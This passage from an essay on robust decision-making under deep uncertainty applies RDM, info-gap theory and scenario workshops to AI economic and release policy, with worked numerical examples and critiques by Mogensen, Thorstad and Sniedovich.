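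RAND used scenario discovery in a debate about terrorism insurance. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress guaranteed to cover part of insurers' losses from very large attacks. In 2007 it had to decide whether to renew the guarantee, and wanted to know whether this would cost or save taxpayers money. RAND ran a model with 17 uncertain factors thousands of times. According to Lempert and colleagues, two factors best distinguished the futures in which the guarantee saved money: the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would choose to compensate. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had assumed a share of zero, at which the guarantee cost taxpayers money, but it saved them money at almost any other share. Congress renewed the guarantee, and RAND says its own analysis contributed significantly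 to the debate.

Once analysts know where a policy fails, they can compare it with alternatives. Suppose the government could add wage insurance for displaced workers to its automation subsidy. Inside the box of six failures, this would improve the result by 24 points. Everywhere else, the cost of the insurance would make the result 6 points worse. If the box has probability $p$, wage insurance is worth adding when

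$$24p > 6(1-p) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > 20\%$$

The parties don't have to agree on $p$, only on whether it is above 20%. If one estimates 25% and another 90%, both want the insurance. If their estimates fall on both sides of 20%, they still disagree, but the analysis has narrowed the dispute to a question they can investigate.

The next step is to revise the policy and test it again. The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in Southern California, wrote a 25-year plan in 2005 without considering climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 futures, and it missed its cost goal in nearly 120 of them. Costs were high when three changes happened together: rainfall declined by at least 10%, the amount of water reaching underground reserves fell by at least 3%, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected.

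RAND then simulated a version with the same early investments in which the agency compared projected supply and demand every five years and took corrective action if the gap grew too large. Failures dropped to about 30. The agency chose a version that also expanded water recycling and storage early on, which failed in 25 futures. Most of the improvement therefore came from letting the plan change. Neither Gan's lab nor the climate policies of Rennels and colleagues could adjust in this way. But the simulated agency always notices the gap and acts on it, and a real regulator might not.

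RDM analysts may also search for futures that contradict their conclusion. A climate study by Robalino and Lempert (2000), the main example in Mogensen and Thorstad's *Tough enough?* (2022), compared carbon taxes, subsidies for clean technology, and both together in 1,611 futures. The combination was more robust, although taxes alone did better when climate damage was small and markets adopted new technology smoothly. This comparison covered only six of the model's thirty uncertain factors, so Robalino and Lempert used an algorithm to search the others for a counterexample, and it found none. This is a much better test than rerunning the same futures, although the algorithm could find only futures that the model could produce.

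### 81 packages of automation incentives

In *Managing AI's Economic Future*, Sytsma (2025) uses RDM to study how a government can maintain or speed up economic growth while limiting inequality, when competition between the United States and China may spread AI through the economy before there is a coherent policy.

Sytsma distinguishes two kinds of automation. Horizontal automation replaces human labor, for example when an AI system takes over insurance claims from clerks. Vertical automation improves processes that machines already carry out, for example when an insurer upgrades the software that processes its claims. A government can encourage or discourage each kind. Sytsma simulates 81 packages of such incentives and disincentives across thousands of futures, which differ in how fast automation proceeds, how much productivity improves and how strongly tasks complement one another.

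Tasks are complements when doing more of one makes the other more valuable. A small calculation, which is not taken from Sytsma's model, shows why this matters. Suppose output depends on an automated task at level $A$ and a human task at level $H$. Both start at 1, output is 1, and each task earns what an additional unit of it contributes, so workers receive half of all income. Vertical automation then raises $A$ to 10. If the tasks are perfect substitutes, output is their average. It rises to 5.5, and the workers' share of income falls to 9%. If they are fairly strong complements, output might instead be

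$$Y = \frac{2}{1/A + 1/H}$$

Output then rises only to 1.8, but the workers' share increases to 91% because human work is now the bottleneck. However good the machines become at their own task, output cannot exceed 2 without more human work or horizontal automation, in which machines take over the human task too. The same incentive for vertical automation can therefore produce fast growth with a falling share for workers or slow growth with a rising one, depending on how far AI complements human work, which nobody knows in advance.

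Sytsma scores the packages by the annual growth of income and of inequality. He also measures each package's regret and its robustness, which he defines as the probability of achieving the desired outcome across the simulated futures.

Sytsma's clearest finding is that all of the best packages include strong incentives for vertical automation, whatever the objective. It is less clear how to treat horizontal automation, the spread of machines to new tasks. A government could strongly encourage that too, or moderate it. The better choice depends mainly on how difficult new tasks are to automate and how quickly automation would spread by itself. For a government that wants to at least maintain historical growth while managing inequality, Sytsma suggests strong incentives for vertical automation and moderate limits on horizontal automation.

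Sytsma thinks governments could do much of this through existing institutions, such as tax rules, professional standards and labor organizations, without necessarily creating new restrictions. But they would first need to tell the two kinds of automation apart, and he calls for better ways to measure them in firms and industries. This could be difficult because one purchase can produce both kinds, as when an insurer upgrades its software and the new version also handles complicated claims that used to go to a clerk. A tax credit for vertical automation would give the insurer a reason to describe the whole purchase as an upgrade.

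The results also depend on how much growth the government wants. Several approaches achieve moderate growth, but fewer achieve higher targets. Growth fast enough to change which countries lead the world economy requires more specific policies and technological conditions, even if the government accepts more inequality. The outcome of robust satisficing always depends on the chosen standard, as the licensing example showed.

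The preference for vertical incentives therefore holds when the objective changes, but it might not hold under a different set of futures. Strong incentives could appear in every top package and still do worse than weak ones in some futures. The choice about horizontal automation does change with two features of the futures. A government could track how fast automation spreads and adjust its incentives in response, much as the water agency decided to review its plan every five years.

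Other researchers have proposed using RDM for AI safety policy, but Sytsma's study is about growth and inequality. His measures would not lower a policy package's score for making a catastrophe more likely. Vertical automation could include improving AI systems that already help with AI research, which might bring dangerous capabilities sooner. Someone who worries about misalignment could therefore accept all of Sytsma's results and still oppose the policy he suggests.

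In a later report, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) addresses safety more directly, by assuming that the problem has been solved. He compares an economy that limits AI to assisting people with one in which AI agents can replace workers and researchers. The simulations run from 2025 to 2045, with uncertain factors drawn at random. The economy with agents grows faster by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year and a median of 2.6 points. The economy with assistive AI grows faster in about 2% of simulations.

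Sytsma also calculates that, to make up for the lost growth, limiting AI to an assistive role would need to bring other benefits, such as greater safety, worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times current annual GDP, depending on how averse to risk people are. If a catastrophe cost 50 years of GDP, the limit would have to reduce its probability by between 2.4 and 5.6 percentage points to be worthwhile. The 50-year figure is hypothetical, and a higher one would make the required reduction smaller. RDM encourages this kind of calculation because it shows what people would have to believe to prefer one policy to the other.

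### What a success rate measures

The average in Sytsma's later report is higher than the median because some of the simulations produce extremely fast growth. How much these simulations raise the average depends on how often the computer draws them. The robustness measure in his study of incentives has a similar weakness. A package that meets its goal in 700 of 1,000 simulated futures has a success rate of 70%, but 70% is its probability of success only if every simulated future is equally likely.

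The algebra is simple. Let $u(a,s)$ be 1 if policy $a$ meets the standard in future $s$ and 0 if it doesn't. The success rate over $N$ futures is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_s u(a,s)$$

This is the formula for expected value, with a probability of $1/N$ for each future. Mogensen and Thorstad note that Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta, who wrote one of the standard early papers on robustness in 1972, recognized that their measure was also equivalent to expected value with equal probabilities.

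Even with equal weights, the share of futures in which automation is fast depends on how analysts describe the uncertainty. Suppose that in the subsidy example "fast" means that automation reaches half of all tasks within 10 years, and that the analysts think reaching that point could take 5 to 50 years. If they sample the number of years evenly, automation is fast in 5/45 of the futures, or 11%. They could instead evenly sample the annual rate of progress, from 1/50 to 1/5 of the way to that point per year. Automation is then fast in 56% of the futures, although the range of possibilities is the same.

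The subsidy fails when automation is fast and the productivity gain is one of the three lowest levels, which make up 60% of the futures. This failure box contains about 7% of the futures if analysts sample years and 33% if they sample rates. Wage insurance is worth adding if the probability of landing in the box is above 20%. A government that treated these shares as probabilities would therefore reject the insurance if analysts sampled years and adopt it if they sampled rates, even if everyone's views about AI stayed the same.

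Forecasts of AI's economic effects differ enough for this to matter. A working paper for the Anthropic Institute by Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) describes three scenarios for 2030. In the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and the economy grows by 15% a year. In the survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario of exceptionally rapid AI progress. An analyst who weighted three such scenarios equally would give the fastest one more than twice the weight those economists did.

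Other RDM results depend less on the sampling. The boundary between success and failure comes from the model, so simulating more futures on one side doesn't move it. The 20% threshold for wage insurance doesn't move either, as long as the points gained and lost on each side stay the same. As in the licensing example, adding similar futures doesn't change the largest regret. PRIM is more sensitive to the sampling, because it selects its slices by counting simulated failures.

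Analysts can check how much the sampling matters by recalculating each success rate with different weights, perhaps including the economists' 14%. If a package with strong vertical incentives does at least as well as the alternatives in nearly every future, it will keep its lead under almost any weighting. The choice about horizontal automation is more sensitive to the weights, because it depends on how often new tasks are hard to automate and how often automation spreads quickly in the simulation.

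### Can robustness do without probabilities?

The policy with the highest expected value under someone's best guess may be disastrous under other estimates that the evidence doesn't rule out. One response is to judge each policy by its expected result under the most pessimistic estimate, but this ignores all the moderate ones. Mogensen and Thorstad think robustness is appealing because it uses the whole range of estimates and favors a policy that does well under more of them.

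They then ask what "more" means. Suppose the parties can agree only that the chance of the failure box is between 0 and 80%. Wage insurance is better above 20%, which is three quarters of the range. An analyst who calls it the robust choice for that reason is giving equal weight to every estimate in the range. If those weights are probabilities, the analyst can average the estimates into a single probability of 40%, which the parties said they did not have. Leonard Savage made the same objection to placing probabilities on probabilities.

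Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible answer. The weights are probabilities only if one of the estimates is correct and the analyst is unsure which. Some philosophers think that when evidence is incomplete, the analyst should consider the whole range and treat no single number in it as correct. "Three quarters of the range favors insurance" would then describe the range rather than express a probability.

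Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure how persuasive this answer is, and they point out that many writers on deep uncertainty call probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct probability exists. The answer also fails when analysts count futures instead of estimates, because exactly one future will come true. RDM studies commonly count futures, as Sytsma does to measure robustness, so the objection applies to his study in its strongest form.

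A defender of RDM could accept the objection and say that the method only had to stop a shaky estimate from deciding everything, not avoid probabilities altogether. Equal weights would be acceptable as one openly stated assumption among several, provided analysts also tried others. This is probably the best defense, but it means giving up the claim that a success rate can rank policies without probabilities. If two reasonable sets of weights favor different packages, the parties have to choose between the weights or go back to comparing the packages' strengths and weaknesses.

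### Why settle for good enough?

Mogensen and Thorstad also object that a desire for robustness doesn't explain why anyone should settle for a good enough result. In the 1960s, Martin Starr proposed choosing the policy that has the highest expected value under the largest share of possible probability estimates. His rule is a way to seek robustness, but it still involves finding the best policy under each estimate. A government that wants robustness therefore needs a further reason to count the cases in which a policy is good enough instead of those in which it is best.

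The economist Herbert Simon defended stopping at the first acceptable option because a longer search takes time and effort. This is a good reason to simulate 1,000 futures instead of a billion. But his argument doesn't help much in choosing among Sytsma's 81 packages, because the computer has already simulated them all and the analyst can compare them.

Mogensen and Thorstad find a better reason to prefer robust satisficing to Starr's rule in voting theory. They treat each probability estimate as a voter. Starr's rule then works like an election in which everyone votes for one favorite, while robust satisficing works like approval voting, in which people vote for every option they find acceptable. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a climate policy that combines a tax with a subsidy, and 40% prefer a tax alone. If everyone votes for one favorite, the combined policy wins. But if the ballot lists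 two versions of it, one with a larger subsidy, its supporters may split evenly, giving each version 30%, and the tax wins with 40%. Approval voting usually avoids this, because most people who accept one version will accept the other.

The problem could easily arise with 81 packages of incentives, since many may be nearly identical. If analysts counted how often each package came first, similar packages might split the first places and each rank below a worse package that is unlike the others. Counting how often each package reaches a growth target avoids this, since several packages can succeed in the same future.

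This advantage requires a fixed standard. RDM studies often define success as low regret, which depends on which policies are on the list. In the licensing example, audits have a regret of 30 or less in all four scenarios and licensing in only three, so a government that tolerates 30 points of regret would choose audits. Adding wide access to the list pushes audits over that limit under power concentration, so audits and licensing each meet it in three scenarios. With a fixed standard of 40 points, audits pass in all four scenarios whether or not wide access is on the list.

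RAND's researchers defend regret by arguing that leaders want choices that won't look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad give this argument less weight than protection from vote-splitting. They also think regret is a poor measure of catastrophe. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the planet uninhabitable, people would call it a catastrophe even if they learned that it had already been too late for any policy to prevent it. The same problem arises in Gan's scenario, where regret is zero but catastrophe is nearly certain.

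However, a fixed standard discards a lot of information. If the standard is 3% growth, 2.9% and a collapse both count as failures. A policy could also be worse than another in every future and still tie with it, if both always meet the standard. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that a government could use robust satisficing to narrow the list and then choose among the remaining policies on other grounds. They also acknowledge a harder problem, which is that approval voting may be better than voting for one favorite but may not be the best system available. Other systems let voters rank the candidates and need no standard of acceptability. If one of those works better, the analogy no longer favors satisficing.

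### Protection against a simplified model

Another argument for satisficing is that choosing the policy with the highest score risks overfitting. Any model of AI and the economy leaves out a lot, and the top-scoring policy may be one that is unusually well suited to the model's mistakes. This problem gets worse as the list of options grows. Suppose all 81 packages were equally good, and the estimate for each had an independent, normally distributed error. The package with the highest estimate would then look better than it was by about 2.4 standard deviations.

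Satisficing can help because it ignores small differences between policies that are both good enough. Suppose packages P and Q both meet the standard in nine of ten futures, with P ahead by a tenth of a point each time, but in the tenth Q meets it and P falls far short. P would win a count of first places by nine to one, even though Q succeeds in all ten futures and P in only nine. If the model's estimates are often wrong by half a point, P's nine small leads are probably meaningless, and Q is the better choice.

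The general idea has some support. Mogensen and Thorstad mention research showing that simple rules that ignore part of the evidence sometimes outperform complicated ones, because complicated rules also pick up random error. They suggest that similar effects could conceivably justify some of the simplifications RDM analysts make.

But the example doesn't show that satisficing is better than expected value, because expected value would also favor Q if P does badly enough in the tenth future. Analysts can also correct for overfitting directly, by moving extreme estimates closer to the average before they compare policies. And a fixed standard is sensitive to small errors near the threshold. If a package needs 3% growth to pass and the model projects 3.1%, an error of half a percentage point could turn a success into a failure.

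The calculation for 81 packages also exaggerates the danger, because a single model produces all the estimates. An error that raises every package's score by the same amount doesn't affect their ranking. Errors that favor one kind of policy are more serious, and simulating more futures may not reveal them. If the model overstates the benefits of vertical automation, for example, it may do so in every future. Strong vertical incentives would then appear in every top package, whether packages are chosen by counting successes or by highest score.

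Defenders can also compare satisficing to engineers' safety margins. A bridge built to hold several times its expected load may survive dangers that nobody predicted, and a policy that performs acceptably in every known future may do better in unknown ones. The comparison works well if the unknown danger resembles the known ones, as many kinds of overload do, but less well when protecting against one danger increases another, such as when licensing increases the risk of power concentration.

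Researchers have tested how people use RDM and what they think of it, but Mogensen and Thorstad point out that nobody has been able to observe how decisions made with it turn out over the very long periods that interest them. Decisions with shorter-term effects could provide evidence sooner. If a government adopted Sytsma's incentives, it could compare growth and inequality over the following ten years with the simulated results, although this would be a more direct test of the model than of the rule for choosing a package.

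## Info-gap robustness in a choice between light and strict release rules

The success rates RDM analysts report depend on which futures they choose to simulate. Info-gap theory starts from a single best estimate instead. The analyst works out how wrong the estimate could be before each policy stops being acceptable, then prefers the policy that tolerates the largest error. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed the theory from his work on mechanical reliability. According to Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*, researchers have since explored uses in conservation, medicine, economics and finance.

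The first example in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness* (2020) is a beam of length $\ell$ with a support at each end. The engineer knows the usual load, a uniform $w$ per meter, and the bending moment $M$ (the turning force inside the beam) at which the beam fails, but not how far the load might depart from the usual one. She can calculate the largest departure that cannot break the beam, which is $8M/\ell^2 - w$. Shorter and stronger beams tolerate larger departures, so she can compare designs without assigning a probability to any load.

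To do the same for policies, an analyst needs a model that gives the loss $L(q,u)$ from policy $q$ when the uncertain quantities take the values $u$. The analyst also needs a critical loss $L_c$, the most that the decision maker will tolerate, and a family of sets $U(\alpha)$ around the best estimate. The number $\alpha$ is the horizon of uncertainty. At $\alpha=0$ the set contains only the estimate, and as $\alpha$ increases the sets grow, each containing all the smaller ones. Nobody has to say how large $\alpha$ really is. The robustness of a policy is the largest $\alpha$ at which even the worst case in the set stays within the critical loss:

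$$\hat{\alpha}(q,L_c)=\max\Big\{\alpha : \max_{u\in U(\alpha)} L(q,u)\le L_c\Big\}$$

If a policy misses the standard even when the estimate is correct, its robustness is zero.

### When only the probability is uncertain

Suppose a government must choose between light and strict rules for releasing new AI models. The loss from each set of rules is its cost plus the probability of catastrophe times the damage that would remain under those rules. The numbers in this example are invented. The best estimate of the probability is 0.5%.

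| | Cost | Remaining damage | Expected loss at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 1 | 800 | 5 |
| Strict rules | 6 | 200 | 7 |

A government that trusts the 0.5% estimate will choose light rules. If it doubts the estimate, it can allow the true probability to differ from 0.5% by up to $\alpha$ times 0.5%. The highest probability is then $(1+\alpha)\times 0.5\%$, and the largest losses are $5+4\alpha$ under light rules and $7+\alpha$ under strict ones.

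If the government will tolerate an expected loss of up to 10, light rules are acceptable up to a catastrophe probability of 1.125%, which gives them a robustness of 1.25. Strict rules are acceptable up to 2%, a robustness of 3, so they are the info-gap choice. The limit of 10 applies only to the expected loss. A catastrophe would cause damage of 200 under strict rules or 800 under light rules, far above 10.

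The choice also depends on how much loss is tolerable. The robustness of light rules starts from zero at a tolerable loss of 5 and rises by a quarter of a point for each extra unit of loss. The robustness of strict rules starts from zero at a loss of 7 and rises by a full point per unit. The two policies are equally robust, at 0.67, when the tolerable loss is about 7.67. Light rules are more robust below that point and strict rules above it.

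Ben-Haim draws the general lesson from curves like these that estimated performance has no robustness. Light rules, for example, produce a loss of 5 or less only if the probability is no higher than the estimate. A second lesson is that gaining any robustness requires accepting a worse result. He concludes that info-gap theory does not determine a single rational decision, because the preferred option can change with the standard.

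Ben-Haim calls this kind of choice an "innovation dilemma", in which one option looks better but is more uncertain. *Info-Gap Theory* (Ben-Haim, 2025) applies the idea to public policy, where a promising new policy is less familiar than the standard approach. In the release example, light rules have the better estimated outcome, but that outcome worsens more if the probability estimate is too low. In a 2019 post for Integration and Implementation Insights, Ben-Haim advises identifying the essential outcomes and choosing the option that secures them most robustly. Here that means first deciding how much loss is tolerable.

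The theory also defines a policy's opportuneness, the smallest $\alpha$ at which a much better result than expected becomes possible. If a loss of 3 would count as a windfall, light rules could produce one at an $\alpha$ of only 0.5, because their loss falls to 3 at a probability of 0.25%. Strict rules carry a loss of 6 before any damage, so no error in the probability could produce the windfall.

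At a tolerable loss of 10, the government can make the same choice without the 0.5% estimate. Strict rules meet the standard whenever light rules do, and at probabilities between 1.125% and 2% only strict rules meet it. As with the wage insurance in the RDM example, experts only have to say whether the probability might lie between those two figures. If they are sure it is below 1.125%, both policies are acceptable and the government can choose on other grounds, such as cost.

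*Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) describes an example of the same shortcut. Analysts of Boston's water supply first required the reservoirs to meet demand with 95% reliability, then calculated which combinations of rainfall and temperature would make the reservoirs miss that target. Climate scientists could then focus on whether the future would be too dry, instead of forecasting the whole climate. Like any pass-or-fail standard, this hides how badly a policy fails. In the release example, both policies fail at a probability of 5%, but light rules lose 41 and strict rules lose 16.

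### When the costs are uncertain too

The calculation so far assumes that the government knows exactly what each set of rules will cost. Suppose the costs could be wrong by the same proportion as the probability. At horizon $\alpha$, every part of the loss can then be up to $1+\alpha$ times its estimate, so the largest loss is $5(1+\alpha)$ under light rules and $7(1+\alpha)$ under strict rules. With the same estimates and the same tolerable loss of 10 as before, the robustness of light rules is 1.0 and that of strict rules is 0.43, which reverses the earlier ranking.

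Raising the standard won't reverse the ranking again. Light rules now have the smaller estimated loss, and a given proportional error adds less to that loss, so there is no longer an innovation dilemma and the two lines never cross. When every part of the loss has the same proportional uncertainty, ranking policies by robustness gives the same order as ranking them by estimated loss, so the government's info-gap analysis leads to the same choice as its estimate.

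At a tolerable loss of 10, the reversal happens once costs are about 26% as uncertain as the probability. For example, if the government thinks the probability could double and the costs could rise by more than about 26%, light rules are more robust. It might know the cost of inspectors and paperwork that accurately. But the main cost of strict rules may be the benefits of AI that people give up, and the estimates Furman collected of AI's effect on productivity growth differ by a factor of ten.

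The results depend on the choice of uncertainty set. The first set with uncertain costs lets the probability and the costs take their worst values together. Ben-Haim often uses ellipsoids, which exclude the most extreme combinations. If the squares of the two proportional errors can add up to at most $\alpha^2$, light rules are still more robust, with a robustness of 1.21 against 0.49 for strict ones. If the errors can instead coincide and the remaining damage is also uncertain in the same proportion, light rules are more robust by a smaller margin at a tolerable loss of 10, with 0.46 against 0.36. Strict rules then become more robust if the government will accept a loss above about 12.8.

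If only the probability is uncertain, the way the sets grow does not affect which rules are more robust. At a tolerable loss of 10, strict rules are more robust whether the sets grow by multiplying the probability, by adding percentage points or in any other way, because a growing set reaches 1.125% before it reaches 2%. The shape of the set matters when two or more quantities are uncertain, because the analyst must then decide how much error in one is comparable to a given error in another.

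In the licensing example, the ranking changed when analysts dropped power concentration from the list of scenarios. Treating the costs as certain has a similar effect here, because it removes every future in which strict rules cost much more than expected. An info-gap analyst doesn't have to list scenarios, but the shape of the uncertainty set still determines which futures the analysis includes and how far the uncertainty must grow before it includes them.

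Because the standard is fixed, adding a third release rule could not change the order of these two, whereas adding wide access changed the order in the licensing example.

### Sniedovich's objections

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has criticized info-gap theory since 2006. Ben-Haim had presented the theory as radically different from every existing theory of decision under uncertainty, but Sniedovich (2007) proves in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* that it is a form of maximin.

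His proof treats the choice as a game. The government names a policy and a horizon $\alpha$, and an opponent then picks the worst case within that horizon. The government scores $\alpha$ if the policy still meets the standard and zero otherwise. In the example with known costs, the government could name light rules and a horizon of 1.25. The opponent would pick a probability of 1.125%, the loss would be exactly 10, and the government would score 1.25. If it named light rules and a horizon of 2, the opponent would pick 1.5%, the loss would be 13, and the score would be zero. Strict rules can score up to 3. Choosing the best guaranteed score therefore gives the same policy as choosing the greatest robustness.

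Ben-Haim has responded that an info-gap analyst can select a policy without specifying how wrong the model is, in a 2010 passage that Sniedovich quotes in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010). To apply ordinary maximin to the losses, the government would need an upper limit on the probability. It would choose light rules if the limit were below 0.83% and strict rules if it were higher. With info-gap, it would instead need to specify the largest loss it would tolerate. Its choice would switch at a loss of 7.67, which is the loss under either policy when the probability is 0.83%.

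Both are right. The proof is correct, but the government in the game maximizes $\alpha$ rather than its worst payoff, so info-gap and ordinary maximin can recommend different policies. Info-gap is useful to a government that can say what loss it will accept but not how high the probability might be. The proof by itself is only a weak objection to info-gap, since Sniedovich doesn't object to maximin as such.

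His more serious objection is that the analysis is local, meaning it examines only the neighborhood of one estimate. Under severe uncertainty that estimate is likely to be poor, and the truth may be far from it. He proves that extending the range of possibilities beyond the point where the most robust policy fails does not change the result. In the release example with known costs, strict rules have a robustness of 3 whether the probability could reach 3% or 50%.

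In *Review 2-2022*, Sniedovich (2022) adds that info-gap robustness is a reinvention of the "radius of stability", a measure that engineers and mathematicians have used since the 1960s for small disturbances around a known value. The radius measures only the distance from that value to the nearest failure. Suppose the government adopted light rules but planned to switch to strict ones if evidence showed that the probability was above 1.5%. This plan would miss the standard between 1.125% and 1.5% but meet it again from there up to 2%. Its robustness would be 1.25, the same as that of light rules with no plan to switch, because the calculation stops at the first failure, at 1.125%.

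Sniedovich's 2007 paper shows how much the most robust choice can depend on the estimates. An investor divides money between two assets and needs a return of at least 10. If the estimated returns are 16 and 14, the most robust choice is to put 60% in the first asset. If both estimates are 20, it is 50%. If the estimates always add up to 30, raising the first from 10 to 20 raises that asset's share from 0% to 100%. An investor who doesn't know which estimates are correct has little reason to follow advice based on any one pair.

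The same test applies to the release example. The table shows each policy's robustness at a tolerable loss of 10 for several estimates of the probability.

| Estimated probability | Light rules, costs known | Strict rules, costs known | Light rules, costs uncertain | Strict rules, costs uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.25 | 19 | 4.56 | 0.61 |
| 0.5% | 1.25 | 3 | 1.0 | 0.43 |
| 1% | 0.13 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
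| 1.5% | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 2.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the costs are known, strict rules are more robust at every probability estimate below 2%, and Sniedovich's objection doesn't affect the choice. When the costs are equally uncertain, light rules are more robust at estimates below 0.83%, and strict rules are more robust between 0.83% and 2%. Expected loss gives the same switching point. Two experts who put the probability at 0.5% and 1% would therefore still recommend opposite policies, the disagreement robust methods are supposed to help with.

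### Ben-Haim's defense

In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, Ben-Haim (2012) replies that starting from an estimate does not make the theory local. The analyst should trust a policy with small robustness only near the estimate, but can be more confident in one with large robustness because it will work over a wide range of errors. Whether a given robustness is large enough is a judgment, like others risk analysts make. He also thinks that worst-case analysis works well when people can identify a meaningful worst case, but that they often can't for poorly understood or changing systems.

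This reply is fair if analysts report how robust each policy is as well as which is most robust. In AI policy, however, the amount may be discouragingly low. A robustness of 3 covers probabilities only up to four times the estimate, while the middle half of the forecasts that Koh and Sanguanmoo cited spans a factor of about 100. If credible estimates ran from 0.05% to 5%, neither policy would meet the standard over the whole range. To judge whether 3 is large, the government has to compare it with the spread of the estimates, so it needs some idea of the range that info-gap was meant to let it leave open.

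Ben-Haim also argues that a more robust policy is often more likely to succeed, even when nobody knows the probabilities. His simplest case is a choice between keeping a current method, whose result is certain, and adopting an uncertain innovation. If the current method meets the standard, it is sure to succeed, so the innovation can't be more likely to succeed. If the current method falls short, it is sure to fail, and the innovation is at least as likely to succeed. The decision maker can therefore choose between them without knowing any probabilities for the innovation.

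The release example with known costs has the same property. Strict rules meet the standard of 10 whenever light rules do, so they are at least as likely to meet it whatever anyone believes about the probability of catastrophe. This argument fails when costs are also uncertain. Light rules then have a robustness of 1.0, compared with 0.43 for strict rules, but they are not always more likely to meet the standard. If the cost estimates are accurate and there is a 30% chance that the probability of catastrophe is 1.5% instead of 0.5%, light rules have a 70% chance of meeting the standard and strict rules are certain to meet it. If instead the probability estimate is accurate and there is a 30% chance that both policies cost twice as much as expected, light rules are certain to meet the standard and strict rules have a 70% chance. Ben-Haim acknowledges that greater robustness does not always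 mean a higher chance of success.

He also points to evidence that foraging animals and investors often behave as info-gap theory would recommend, and argues that competition would have eliminated this behavior if it worked badly. This is some evidence that the strategy works for repeated choices. It is much weaker evidence for a government choosing release rules, which has no long record of similar choices to learn from and may not get a second attempt after a catastrophe.

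## Choosing policies through written scenarios and workshops

An info-gap analyst needs a best estimate and a formula for the loss, but most people who call an AI policy robust have neither. They describe one or more futures in prose, discuss what a government should do, and recommend whatever seems to work in those futures.

The RAND paper *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) describes six broad strategies and ends with several "no-regret" steps. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a workshop where 46 people looked for measures worth starting now whichever of two futures happens. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes testing policies by writing plausible stories in which those policies make the world better. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha,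 2026) proposes a registry where AI labs and government agencies would file their planned responses to a shared set of scenarios.

| | Who writes the futures | How many | How people judge the options | Forgone benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazarr and Agachi | The two researchers, after surveying existing strategies | Six strategies, which are not futures | Argument in prose | No calculation in their summary |
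| Partnership on AI | The organizers, drawing partly on OECD modeling | Two | Participants vote | Not calculated |
| AI Futures Project | Whoever makes the proposal | At least one, preferably many | The story must be plausible and solve the hard problems | Only if the writer includes them |
| Mengesha | An independent panel | No fixed number | A public authority would assess the filed plans | Scenarios specify harms |

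### Strategies are not futures

In a payoff table, the six strategies in the RAND paper would be the rows, because they are things the United States could do, and possible futures would be the columns. Officials can start on a step common to all six strategies before they agree on a goal, but the step may still fail in some futures. For example, all six might need more data centers, and that spending would be wasted if AI progress stalled. Mazarr and Agachi recognize that the shape of the transition is uncertain and that its effects may take longer than enthusiasts claim. Analysts therefore need to check any claim of no regret against slow, fast and stalled progress as well as against the six strategies.

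Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, propose a strategy in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that is meant to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes. They advise the United States neither to race toward AGI nor to slow its development, but to make the AI industry more resilient, prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled military capabilities and keep its options open. This is close to robust satisficing, with avoiding disaster as the standard. A strategy can meet that standard in every future and still have large regret in some of them. For example, if the first country to reach AGI gained an overwhelming and lasting advantage, the United States might wish it had raced.

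### Voting on two futures

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings AI companies together with civil society groups, held its workshop in Washington on July 29 and 30, 2026. It partnered with the Windfall Trust, which works on sharing the economic gains from AI. About a third of the participants came from industry, and most of the others came from unions and civil society. Both scenarios are set in 2030. In "Slow", AI disrupts work gradually, and people have unstable earnings or fewer hours than they want. In "Fast", jobs disappear faster than new ones appear.

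Small groups revised a starter list of measures and then voted for the ones they found most promising. In the discussions about the United States, the measures with more support included taxes on wealth generated by AI, wider collective bargaining, more generous unemployment insurance, much more training, and public services that don't depend on having a job. In the global discussions, those with more support included open models trained on local data and worker protections in government purchasing.

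A vote like this combines two judgments, how well a measure works in each future and how likely each future is, and the participants disagreed about the likelihoods. Suppose 23 of the 46 expect Slow, 23 expect Fast, and each has one vote. A measure that works only in Slow could get 23 votes and one that works only in Fast could get the other 23, leaving none for a measure that works fairly well in both. Organizers can avoid this by asking everyone to rate each measure once for Slow and once for Fast, then keeping those that pass both times.

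Participants did not always agree on whether a measure suited both the Slow and Fast scenarios. Those discussing the United States generally prioritized training in both. Those in the global discussions were more likely to see training as a measure for the Slow scenario, and leaned toward public investment and social protection in the Fast scenario.

Many participants also worried that their measures might be too small for the Fast scenario. Regret would not show this problem, just as it did not show that catastrophe was nearly certain in one of Gan's scenarios.

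Some groups proposed triggers that would automatically expand support such as unemployment insurance. A trigger can reduce regret because the government pays for the expansion only in futures where people need it. Others replied that governments have built such policies only after a crisis forced them to.

The Partnership on AI does not estimate how much benefit would be lost by adopting the measures. A tax on capital gains, for instance, might discourage investment that would have raised wages. Both futures also assume that AI keeps improving. If the industry collapsed instead, a tax on its gains would raise little money, and a government that had promised new universal services would have to fund them another way.

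### Writing a plan out as a story

In the AI Futures Project's method, someone with a proposal writes a story in which the proposal helps, repeatedly asking what happens next. They also ask whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests. If they can't write a plausible story, the proposal probably has a flaw.

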